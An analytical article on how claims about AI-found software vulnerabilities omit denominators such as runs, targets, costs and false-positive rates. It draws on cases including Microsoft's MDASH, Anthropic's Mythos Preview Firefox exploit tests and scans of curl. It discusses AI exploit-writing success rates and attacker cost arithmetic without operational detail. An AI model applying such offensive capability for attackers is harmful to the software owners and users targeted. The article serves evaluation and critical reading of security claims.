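# Missing denominators and selective reporting in claims that AI finds software vulnerabilities

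## From scanned code to a published count: the stages and the terms

AI systems built on large language models can search software for security flaws, and the companies and researchers who run them usually announce the results as a count, such as 16 vulnerabilities in Windows or 59 bug reports on Linux. To judge such a count, a reader needs a denominator, which is a total to compare it with. This could be the number of programs searched, the money spent, or the number of suspected flaws that someone had to check. Announcements often omit these totals.

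A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something its owners never meant to allow, such as running the attacker's own code on their machine. A false positive is a false alarm, which *Characterizing and Mitigating False-Positive Bug Reports in the Linux Kernel* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as correct behaviour that someone mistakenly flags as a defect. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number, such as CVE-2026-33827, that gives everyone the same name for a disclosed vulnerability. It does not measure severity. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) reviews 481 CVEs in the core of the Linux operating system and finds none that generally called for an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups.

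Most researchers use "zero-day" to mean a vulnerability that the software's makers did not know about when someone else found it, and so had had zero days to fix. News about patches often uses the word more narrowly, for a flaw that attackers exploited before a fix existed. Counts based on these different definitions can't be meaningfully compared. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search commercial programs without their source code, lists 39 zero-days in Windows, all of which the researchers disclosed to Microsoft. *Microsoft Patches Record 974 Vulnerabilities, Including Two Exploited Zero-Days* (Arghire, 2026) applies the word to only two of the 974 flaws that Microsoft fixed in September 2026, the two that attackers had already exploited.

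### The stages of a scan

Seven stages lie between a scan and a headline, and the people running the scan could publish a number at each.

Researchers first choose targets, which are the programs, projects or parts of them that the AI system will search. They should publish the number of targets, including those where the system found nothing. This can be brief. For example, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which compares AI models on compiled Windows code, specifies twelve targets from one dated build of Windows 11.

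The next stage is the run, a single attempt to find a vulnerability, from the prompt to the final answer, whether or not it finds anything. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so operators may run a system on the same target many times. A flaw found in one of two hundred runs is weaker evidence of skill than one found in every run. Reports should give the number of runs and the money spent or tokens used, where tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. The Windows kernel benchmark allows each search 3 million tokens of model output in its main comparison. A fixed limit makes even a result of zero informative, because the reader knows how much output the model was allowed.

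The runs produce candidates, which are suspected vulnerabilities that the system has reported but nobody has checked yet. The number of candidates depends on the counting rule, since ten runs can report the same flaw ten times. A publisher should therefore say whether it counted them before or after merging duplicates. The Windows kernel benchmark counts unique bugs separately for each model, so adding the models' totals could still count some bugs more than once.

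The next stage is triage, in which security teams decide which candidates are real, how serious they are and which to report. Software can do part of this for some flaws. A crash oracle such as AddressSanitizer detects memory errors as a program runs, so an input that triggers it shows that the error exists, though not that an attacker could exploit it. Other flaws, such as a missing permission check, may need a human reviewer. When reviewers don't have time to check every candidate, the number they reviewed should be published alongside the number the system produced.

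A candidate becomes a confirmed finding when it passes a named check of whether it is real. The check may be a test or a review by an outside firm or the maintainer, the person responsible for the software project, who decides whether a reported flaw is real and gets fixed. The numbers to publish at this stage are how many candidates were confirmed and how many were rejected. Together they give precision, the share of reviewed candidates that turn out to be real.

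The remaining stages are sending reports and shipping fixes, and their counts can differ a good deal. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* describes 39 zero-days, of which 23 had received CVE identifiers at the time of writing, and the work had earned $203,000 in bounties. The other 16 are not necessarily false alarms, because Microsoft may still have been assessing some or may have judged that they did not merit an identifier.

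A Microsoft project on the Linux kernel produced even more numbers that a headline could accurately use. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 59 reports to the kernel's maintainers, 38 fixes that they merged, 33 CVEs and eight demonstrated exploits that give an ordinary local user full control of the machine. Because Zhang published all four numbers, a reader can see that roughly two in three reports had led to a merged fix. But all four come from the end of the process, so a reader cannot work out from them how many candidates the team discarded before it sent the first report.

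### Why the failures go missing

Two related errors can occur when only the later stages are public. In selective reporting, a publisher chooses which results to publish based on how they came out. In survivorship bias, a reader judges a method by its successes because its failures are not visible, which can happen even when no one has tried to conceal anything. For example, the CVE catalogue does not record AI searches that found nothing, so even a careful study of every AI-discovered CVE would not show how often such searches fail.

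*The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the same problem in science, where one cannot tell how many studies researchers have carried out but never reported. By convention, many fields treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. If a hundred teams test effects that do not exist, about five will get a significant result by chance. If journals print those five and the other 95 stay in file drawers, every published result on the subject will be a false positive.

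Rosenthal called this the extreme view of the problem and proposed bounding it by calculating how many unreported null results would overturn a conclusion. There is good evidence for milder forms. A 2009 Cochrane review by Hopewell and colleagues, quoted on the University of Texas web page *COMMON MISTEAKS*, concluded that a clinical trial is more likely to reach print, and gets there sooner, if its results are positive.

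The analogy with vulnerability research holds only in part. In psychology, unpublished null results can mean that a published effect was a fluke. But a buffer overflow that a maintainer has reproduced and fixed was real, however many fruitless runs came before it. Leaving out the failures instead distorts inferences about the system that found it, such as how often it succeeds, how much each success costs, or how much noise a maintainer would have to put up with. Buyers, maintainers and policymakers mostly want to know these things.

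### Two invented systems with the same headline

Suppose two companies each announce that their AI system has found 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Company A's system scanned 25 projects for $5,000, and maintainers rejected five of its reports. Company B's system scanned 5,000 projects for $2 million, and maintainers rejected 900. In both cases, the maintainers ruled on every report and accepted only the 20 that were announced.

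| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the headline | 20 | 20 |
| Projects scanned | 25 | 5,000 |
| Spending | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Rejected reports | 5 | 900 |
| Finds per 100 projects | 80 | 0.4 |
| Spending per find | $250 | $100,000 |
| Real share of all reports | 80% (20 of 25) | about 2% (20 of 920) |

The two systems have identical headlines but differ by a factor of 200 in finds per project and 400 in spending per find. The last row matters most to the maintainers who receive the reports. If a maintainer takes an hour to dismiss a bad report, System A has wasted five hours of maintainers' time and System B has wasted 900, or more than 22 working weeks. Company B's $2 million does not include that time.

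The table isn't enough to show that System A is the better tool. Company A may have picked 25 neglected hobby projects, while Company B may have gone through 5,000 that experts had already searched for years. In that case, Company B's 20 new finds could be the more impressive result. The finds may also differ in severity. With the denominators, readers can see that the two announcements aren't equivalent, and they know to ask how each company chose its projects and how severe the finds are.

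A publisher can also pick the denominator after seeing the results. If Company B's 20 finds were in 20 different projects, it could truthfully announce "20 vulnerabilities across 20 projects" and seem to have outdone Company A. Readers should check whether such a phrase covers every project the system searched or only those where it found something.

### Microsoft's 16 Windows vulnerabilities

On May 12, 2026, Microsoft announced that its researchers had found 16 new vulnerabilities in the networking and authentication parts of Windows with the help of an AI system codenamed MDASH, for "multi-model agentic scanning harness". The Linux reports that Zhang counted came from the same system. Microsoft rated four of the 16 Critical, and all four could let a remote attacker run code.

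Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH as a pipeline with five steps. It first indexes the code and maps where an attacker could get in. "Auditor" agents, which are language models with a specialised task and tools, then produce candidate vulnerabilities, and "debater" agents argue for and against each one. The system next merges duplicates and finally, where the type of flaw allows it, builds and runs an input that triggers the bug. The pipeline drops candidates along the way, so Microsoft could presumably have counted how many entered and left each step.

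Microsoft gave neither MDASH's false positive rates nor the number of candidates behind the 16 CVEs, as iTnews pointed out in *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. The announcement also has no spending figure for them. A later post, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026), put the cost of running MDASH with a new Microsoft model at half that of leading models, but that ratio does not show what a find cost in May. The 16 flaws are in six Windows components, with ten in tcpip.sys, the driver that handles internet traffic. Microsoft did not list any component that MDASH had searched without success.

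Even the period the count covers isn't obvious. Microsoft presented the 16 vulnerabilities as part of that day's monthly patch release, but it had already fixed two of them in April, the two Critical ones it described at length.

Microsoft did address false alarms, writing that every finding inside the company has an owner and a triage process and that "there is no quiet drawer for speculative findings". This is a fair argument that Microsoft has reason to keep false alarms down, since its own engineers must deal with them, but it gives an outsider no way to check how far the company has succeeded. The 16 CVEs are good evidence for the narrower claim that skilled staff with this system found real flaws, some of them severe, in code that specialists had already reviewed heavily, and that Microsoft took the flaws seriously enough to fix them.

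Monthly patch counts have since grown so large that 16 would be a small fraction of them. In July, *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* (Sweezy, 2026) linked Microsoft's use of MDASH to larger monthly releases to come. In November, *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) put the month's new Microsoft CVEs at about 1,090, after some 1,400 in October, and called the overall count "a bit confusing". More searching, better searching or a change in how Microsoft assigns identifiers would each raise such totals, so the totals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

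The same May announcement includes a test with a known denominator. Microsoft ran MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample device driver that it uses in job interviews for security researchers and in which its staff had planted 21 vulnerabilities. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models had almost certainly not seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms. Because Microsoft knew the total, it could calculate recall, the share of all the vulnerabilities present that the system found. Nobody can calculate recall for ordinary software, because the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown.

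That certainty comes from an artificial test. People planted these flaws in an interview exercise, presumably so that a good candidate could find them, and a sample driver has far fewer places where a false alarm could arise than Windows does. Microsoft also described a single run. Even if the 21 flaws were a fair and independent sample of some larger class, a system that finds only 87% of that class would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

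Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would rediscover flaws that the company had since confirmed. It found 96% of 28 past cases in one component and all seven in the other. These flaws were real, which is an advantage over StorageDrive, but the list includes only flaws that somebody had already found, and Microsoft gave no count of false alarms for these scans. The company cautioned that the results do not predict how MDASH will do on the next set of bugs.

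In June Microsoft credited MDASH with ten more Windows CVEs, again without giving the number of candidates or the cost. *Beyond the benchmark* (Microsoft, 2026) does break down the system's failures on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in which the system gets a short description of each flaw it must reproduce. MDASH missed 52. It failed to spot the flaw in eight cases, spotted it but dismissed it as a false positive in ten, and could not build a working demonstration in the other 34. In 44 of the 52 misses, then, MDASH had flagged a real vulnerability but failed to confirm it. If MDASH behaves similarly on Windows, some of the candidates that never became CVEs were also real, and a count of discarded candidates would include real vulnerabilities as well as false alarms.

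## Decide what the claim is meant to prove

The 16 Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft found with MDASH show what the system can do, but not how often it succeeds or how much each success costs. A reader should therefore work out which claim the publisher is making before asking for a denominator. Most claims about AI and vulnerabilities fall into four categories.

| Claim | Invented example | What the publisher needs to show |
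|---|---|---|
| It can be done | "Our system found a new flaw in a web browser" | One verified success and the conditions under which it happened |
| It happens this often | "Our system finds a flaw in one run out of ten" | Every run and every target, including those without a find |
| It costs this much | "A find costs us $500" | All spending, failures included |
| It is better than X | "Our system beats the leading scanner" | Results for both on the same targets, with equal effort and the same judge |

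A claim that an AI system can do something is the only kind that needs no denominator, because one confirmed finding proves it. For such a claim, the reader should check exactly what the system did, because finding a faulty function in a whole operating system is a bigger achievement than spotting the fault after being given the function and a hint.

A claim that AI can't do something needs a denominator. If attempts are independent, a system with a 25% success rate would still fail ten times in a row more than 5% of the time, so ten straight failures don't rule out a rate that high. By the same 5% standard, 250 straight failures rule out success rates of about 1.2% or more.

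When a claim is about frequency, the rate can differ greatly depending on whether successes are divided by runs or by targets. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. The researchers ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It gained full control of the program's execution, the most severe result, on ten separate targets. That is about one run in 700 or, if the ten targets were all in different projects, about one project in 100.

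A claim that one system is better than another needs the most supporting information. If one system gets ten runs on each target and the other gets one, the first will probably find more vulnerabilities even if it is no better at finding them. A more lenient judge can also raise a system's count.

### Two Firefox exploits against 181

An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser, and that researchers had then tested whether it could write exploits for them. An exploit counted as a success if it read and wrote a file on the test machine. The researchers spent about $4,000 on model use and made several hundred attempts (about 350, according to a companion post by Anthropic), two of which worked.

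Those numbers support three of the four kinds of claim: that Opus 4.6 could write a browser exploit under these conditions, that it did so in about 0.6% of attempts, and that each success cost about $2,000. An average attempt cost about $11, but giving that as the price of an exploit would be misleading, because nobody knew beforehand which attempts would work.

In the April launch post, Carlini and colleagues compared those two successes with results from Mythos Preview, which had produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases. They wrote that Opus 4.6 had made "several hundred" attempts, but gave no number for Mythos Preview in either the main text or the footnote on test conditions. According to that footnote, the tests used a set-up that imitated part of Firefox 147, without the browser's process sandbox (a barrier meant to contain an attack that has taken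 over one part of the browser) or its other layers of defence.

Without the number of attempts, the 181 successes show only that Mythos Preview can write such exploits. At Opus 4.6's success rate in March, 181 successes would have taken about 32,000 attempts, so someone who read only the post couldn't rule out that Anthropic had simply made many more attempts with the new model.

Anthropic gave the number of attempts in the model's system card, the long technical document that accompanied the launch. The researchers sorted crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and made five attempts from each, or 250 in total. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of the launch, calculated that 181 out of 250 is 72.4%. Without the number of attempts, the 181 exploits would be an anecdote rather than a measurement of how reliably the model produces one.

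Opus 4.6 took the same 250-attempt test, which makes the comparison a fair one. hugobowne, in *Firefox 147*, transcribes the results from the system card's chart:

| | Full success | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% |

Mythos Preview did about 90 times as well as Opus 4.6 when only full successes count, but less than six times as well when partial ones count too. Both ratios are accurate. Full success is the more natural measure of a working exploit, but a publisher should choose the measure before seeing the results, or report both ratios.

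The 72.4% is also narrower than it seems, because almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different category of crash. Across the whole evaluation, Mythos Preview managed to use four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 only one. Anthropic repeated the test without the two most-used bugs, and Ottenheimer puts Mythos Preview's rate of full success in that version at 4.4%. He concludes that it was then no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, while Anthropic reads the chart as showing that Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

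Which percentage matters depends on the claim. The 72.4% figure is relevant to an attacker who has 50 crashes to choose from, because the attacker needs only one that works, and Anthropic deliberately made choosing part of the task. It is far too high as an estimate of the share of browser flaws the model can exploit, because it mostly counts the same two bugs repeatedly.

Even expert readers misunderstood the number. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, says Mythos Preview turned vulnerabilities it found in Firefox into "181 usable attacks". In fact, Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, Mozilla had fixed them in Firefox 148, and the exploits worked only with some of the browser's defences missing. Anthropic had written in March that the missing defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's exploits.

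Anthropic used the Firefox 147 evaluation again for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In the system card, Anthropic reports that this model substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on Firefox 147 and other evaluations.

### Whether one success is enough

Success rates may hardly matter for judging danger, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Attackers can fail repeatedly on their own computers without anyone noticing. If they can test each exploit automatically, failed attempts use little more than computing time, and they may be able to reuse a working exploit on every machine with the same flaw. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4.6 in March, writing that the model's ability to produce a crude exploit "even if only in a few cases, is concerning".

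The arithmetic gives this argument some support. At a success rate of 0.8%, 287 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one working exploit. Each attempt cost about $11 in March, so the total would be roughly $3,300, which many criminals could afford. Mythos Preview, at 72.4%, would need two attempts to pass 90%. A patient attacker could therefore succeed with either model. But the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance, which probably overstates the weaker model's chances, because more attempts will not help if a flaw is beyond its ability.

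Cost and reliability determine who can attack, how often and how soon. A government agency can easily spend $2,000 on an exploit for one valuable target, but exploits for a thousand different flaws would cost $2 million, even if the others were no harder to develop. Low reliability also slows an attacker down, and a vulnerability loses much of its value to an attacker once users install the fix.

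Skill also limits attackers. Schneier and Lie point out that a model with thousands of false alarms and non-working attacks "still needs skilled and knowledgeable humans" to sort through its output. An expert may be able to pick the one real flaw out of a hundred candidates, but a novice may not know which to pursue. Both could use a model that is usually right, so the false alarm rate affects how many people could become attackers.

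*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker may get only one attempt against a real target. An exploit that usually crashes the target may alert the target's owner before it works. The 72.4% measures how often the model wrote a working exploit in the laboratory, which is different from how often an exploit works when it is used. A full assessment of danger would need both rates.

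A single success also doesn't show that AI has made matters worse. In Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), former FBI cybersecurity official Cynthia Kaiser said that adversaries "have gotten really good without AI" and that ransomware attacks already take less than an hour. To show that a model adds danger, one has to compare what attackers can do with and without it.

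The one-success argument is sound for judging whether a defence is safe to rely on. If an AI system has broken it once under realistic conditions, the defence's owner should fix it without waiting for a success rate. The argument also holds for rich, patient attackers with a single target. It is much less useful for predicting how many attacks will follow or for comparing models. By the standard of one success, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally dangerous on the Firefox test, yet Opus 4.6 was generally available while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. On that test, the case for treating them differently depends on their success rates, which can't be calculated without a denominator.

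### What the April 2026 launch left out

The launch post's boldest claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic projected that total partly from 198 manually reviewed reports. Critics soon objected, but not all to the same thing.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus raised three objections, none about missing denominators: the test had sandboxing turned off, open-weight models (which anyone can download) could already do "a fair amount" of the same work in a simplified set-up, and Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than recent models. The sandbox objection is correct for the Firefox test and limits what that test proves. But Carlini and colleagues also reported a separate browser exploit that did escape the sandboxes. That claim can be verified without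 a denominator, but outsiders could not yet do so because Anthropic was withholding the details.

Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites an experiment by the security company AISLE as evidence about open-weight models. All eight models AISLE tested identified a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised. A reader's comment on the article quotes AISLE's report, which acknowledges that the company gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints. Mythos Preview had started with a project's whole source code and a request to find a vulnerability. AISLE's result is good evidence that cheap models can recognise this flaw when shown where to look, but it does not show that they could have found it unaided.

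Ottenheimer's complaints were mostly about missing figures. On flyingpenguin he listed what he could not find in the system card's section on cybersecurity, including:

- a false positive rate
- a comparison with existing tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash
- a breakdown of the flaws by severity
- the share of finds that were already publicly known
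- a replication by an outside group

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, independently raised the first two of these points in comments excerpted in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She added that withholding the model prevented experts from checking Anthropic's claims. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they compared the launch to "a highlight reel" and said companies should have to disclose aggregate performance figures.

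Anthropic had anticipated some of this. In the launch post, Carlini and colleagues said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would be irresponsible. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They also described the flaws they could discuss as "a lower bound" on what Anthropic and its partners would identify over the following months.

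These are good reasons for withholding the names and details of unpatched flaws, but they don't explain why the post had no false positive rate for Mythos Preview's unfiltered output. Publishing that rate would not help an attacker locate any flaw. The "lower bound" applies only to the number of flaws. Finding more would raise the count, but the success rate, the cost per find and the share of false alarms could each rise or fall.

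Leaving out a figure can make a system look worse or better than it is. Anthropic's post reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 Firefox exploits but omitted the number of attempts, which was 250. A sceptic who guessed tens of thousands would have badly underestimated the system. The post also omitted that nearly all of the successes used the same two bugs, so a reader who assumed 181 different flaws would have overestimated it.

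The model's failures can be misread too. According to the system card, outside testers found that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control network and discovered no new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Ottenheimer took this to mean that it "cannot compromise a properly patched, properly configured target". The card doesn't give the number of attempts behind either failure, so it can't support such a broad claim. Anthropic also noted in the card that the model's performance was still improving when it reached the testers' token limit, so a higher limit might have produced better results.

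By late May, better comparisons were available. Cheng and colleagues described two new academic benchmarks of known, patched vulnerabilities. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses. Every model in the main comparison has the same tools and a limit of 300 turns, and software grades the results. Across two versions of the test, with three attempts each, Mythos Preview earned the highest grade, for being able to run code of its choice, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model in the main comparison earned that grade on any flaw, although one running on its own proprietary tools earned it on two. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

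ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws and a limit of two hours for each. Every model gets the same prompts but runs in the software its developer recommends, so the benchmark compares whole systems more than bare models. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including successes through other flaws, the totals are 226 and 36. This six- to tenfold improvement is far smaller than the 90-fold gap on Firefox, but much too large to dismiss as "little more than a rounding error", which is what Anthropic's advance looked like to Ottenheimer in April.

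## Find out which software was scanned, including where nothing was found

Benchmarks such as ExploitBench give every model the same list of flaws. A company that scans real software picks its own targets, and that choice can affect how many flaws it finds as much as the quality of its system does.

### How the choice of targets changes a count

The first capable tool to scan software that nobody has searched carefully will find the easy flaws. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools (mainly three of them) scanned curl, a program and code library that billions of devices use to transfer data, and their reports led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), says it is natural that later tools find less, because the first ones had "many more and easier bugs to find". He expects any project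 that has never used such tools to have a huge number of flaws. A company can therefore report a bigger number by scanning neglected projects, but it would demonstrate more skill by scanning well-audited ones, even though it would find fewer flaws.

The programming language matters too. In C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory that should be off limits. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, so a scanner working on C code can find a whole class of flaws that is rare elsewhere, and a crash oracle can confirm many of them automatically. AI tools also raise more false alarms on C and C++ code, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*, so choosing such code may increase the number of finds but lower precision. In a mature project the effect on finds may be modest. Curl is written in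 C, and its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 as of November, when Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* estimated that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of them.

Researchers may also do better on software they already know. In May 2026 the security firm Calif described a 21-year-old flaw in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. In *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*, Ryan A. (2026) calls the function that contained the flaw a "vulnerability factory". Calif announced in the same post that it was hiring Stefan Esser, who had been "the PHP security guy" twenty years earlier. Searching code with a long record of flaws is sensible if the aim is to find more of them, but the results are weaker evidence of how the same people and models would do on a program that was new to them.

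Finally, a publisher can leave targets out of its report after seeing the results, because a new flaw in a famous program makes a better story than a week spent on a sound one. Calif's PHP post belonged to a series in which the firm promised to "publish whatever falls out", but that promise doesn't cover scans that found nothing.

### The Mythos Preview scan of curl

One scan by Anthropic's Mythos Preview that found almost nothing became public because the maintainer, Stenberg, wrote about it. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted. His access was delayed for weeks, and eventually an unnamed person who already had access ran the scan and sent him the results, which he dates to May 6, 2026.

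The scan covered about 178,000 lines of curl's code and returned five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The AI system applied that label itself, so the five were only candidates. Curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as "just a bug", and rejected three as false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also listed bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, about twenty by Stenberg's count. He described them as well explained and thought hardly any were false alarms.

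He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that this set-up was much better at finding flaws than earlier tools, but added that curl was only one codebase and that Mythos might do better on others.

The scan's own report suggested a different explanation. It described curl as one of the most heavily tested and audited C codebases and called finds in its most-used parts unlikely. If so, the result reflects well on curl's maintainers but is weak evidence about the model. Many people made this argument to Stenberg after his post. In late May, Stenberg (2026) replied in *The pressure* that curl was perhaps among the most scrutinised code anywhere but still had security problems.

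He was right. Curl's team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. That release came out on June 24 and fixed 18. SecurityWeek reports that four were of medium severity and 14 were low. AISLE found six of the 18, and AISLE (2026) counts one found by researchers using Anthropic's models. One of AISLE's six had been in curl since March 2001, so it was certainly in the code that Mythos Preview scanned.

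Nobody can calculate recall for a program like curl, but flaws found later set an upper limit on it. If all 18 flaws were in the code on the day of the scan, Mythos Preview found about 6% of them. If only half were, it found about 11%. There were clearly many flaws left to find, but none of the 18 rated above medium, and curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

The model may not be the only reason for the misses. The other 17 flaws came from many people using many tools, some of them over several weeks, while the Mythos result came from a first scan by one operator. Stenberg also presumed that the scan had used "a rather high threshold for certainty", which would have discarded some real flaws along with the false alarms. To separate the model's ability from the effects of the set-up, someone would have to rescan the same version of curl with other settings.

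On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanning tool, showed an empty list. Over the next few days AISLE sent curl 29 reports, and the maintainers gave six of them CVE identifiers, all at low severity. Stanislav Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, scores this as "six to zero". Fort is AISLE's founder, but the comparison is more credible than most that companies make about themselves, because Stenberg had published the zeros before AISLE had a result and curl's maintainers judged the reports. Still, it covers a single project, and AISLE was free to write about the one where its rivals were publicly known to have found nothing.

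Three weeks later, on September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw worse than any of AISLE's six. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. She had found it with Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects that sign up. The curl project rated the flaw High, and Stenberg, in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls it one of curl's worst in a long time, though very hard to exploit in practice. It was a memory-safety flaw, and the May scan had reported none of those. Stenberg does not say when the mistake entered the code, so the May scan may have missed it, or it may not have been there yet.

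Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 more claimed vulnerabilities that the same service sent curl in November. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. This acceptance rate was below curl's average for the year, partly because the project had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

So the May result supports only the conclusion that one early scan with Mythos Preview missed at least one old flaw, and probably many, in a program that is hard to search. Neither this result nor the impressive finds that Anthropic chose for its launch show how the model performs on an average project. To judge that, a reader would need the results from all the projects the model scanned. Other maintainers who received reports with equally few findings may have fixed the bug without writing publicly about it.

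### Tests that start from a known flaw

Some tests have no empty scans because the models are given the vulnerable code and don't have to search for it. In AISLE's FreeBSD experiment, all eight models recognised the flaw, but each was given only the function that contained it. The function copies up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for about 96 more. AISLE also told the models in the prompt that the function handles data from the network and that the packet supplies the length. The smallest model, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

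This tests recognition rather than search. The only function was flawed, so every model that answered "vulnerable" was right, as a model that called all code vulnerable would have been. But these models also explained the flaw and worked out roughly how much space was left.

A reader on X, Chase Brower, noticed the gap. He gave one of the models the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran both versions through seven models, in most cases three times each, and added the results to its article. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gives these scores:

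| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Called the repaired version safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

The models correctly called the flawed code vulnerable in all 20 runs, but they also called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19. Four models called both versions vulnerable in every run, though Gemma 4 31B had only one run on the repaired code. A user could not tell from these models' verdicts alone whether the function was safe. The most common argument against the repaired code was that the length could be negative and pass the new check, which is impossible because FreeBSD stores the length as a type that cannot be negative.

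False alarms matter far more when a model searches a whole project than when it is tested on one function. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and one of them is vulnerable. A model that wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions will report about 500 false alarms. At the rate in AISLE's test, 13 in 19, it would report more than 6,800. A freshly repaired function is probably harder to judge than ordinary code, so the rate across a whole project should be lower, but even a low rate can produce many more false alarms than real findings when nearly all the code is sound.

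Fort conceded much of this. He wrote that the models' performance was "an upper bound on what they'd achieve in a fully autonomous scan", and that AISLE had not let the models use tools or run code. He also said the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. In his view, a well-built system narrows a codebase to suspicious functions before a model looks at them, so the isolated test resembles one stage of a real scan. That is fair, but narrowing the codebase is the search step, and the experiment did not test it. AISLE's record in curl is much better evidence that its full system can search, because nobody told the system where curl's flaws were.

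Ten days after the Mythos launch, another security company, Semgrep, tested how models perform when they have more code to search. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes giving five models first the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw and then only the flawed function, with eight runs per model each time. For four of the models, the main finding was the right function with part of the correct explanation in two of 32 runs on the whole file and 22 of 32 runs on the function alone. (Semgrep's text and tables disagree about the fifth, DeepSeek R1.) The contrast was sharper for a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never reported the right function as their main finding in 16 runs on the whole file, but both identified at least part of the flaw in every run on the function.

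The two tests differed only in the amount of surrounding code, so the drop is a good measure of how much isolating the function helps. Even the whole-file test was easier than a real search, because Semgrep had chosen the file.

Semgrep's experiment used only a simple prompt and two flaws. It also left out Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much better that model would have done under the same conditions. Eight misses in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 30%, and, as Semgrep also points out, someone running a cheap model could afford far more than eight attempts. Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. AISLE sells a system that can use any model, and Semgrep, whose business is scanning code, found that conventional filtering followed by a language model worked best.

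### Signs that empty scans are missing

AISLE reports more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects. This is a strong record, since people outside the company validated each one, but Fort does not say how many projects AISLE scanned. It may have scanned only those 30 or so and found something in every one, or it may have scanned 300 and found nothing in about nine out of ten. The average of about six CVEs per project would be the same in both cases, because it leaves out projects where nothing was found.

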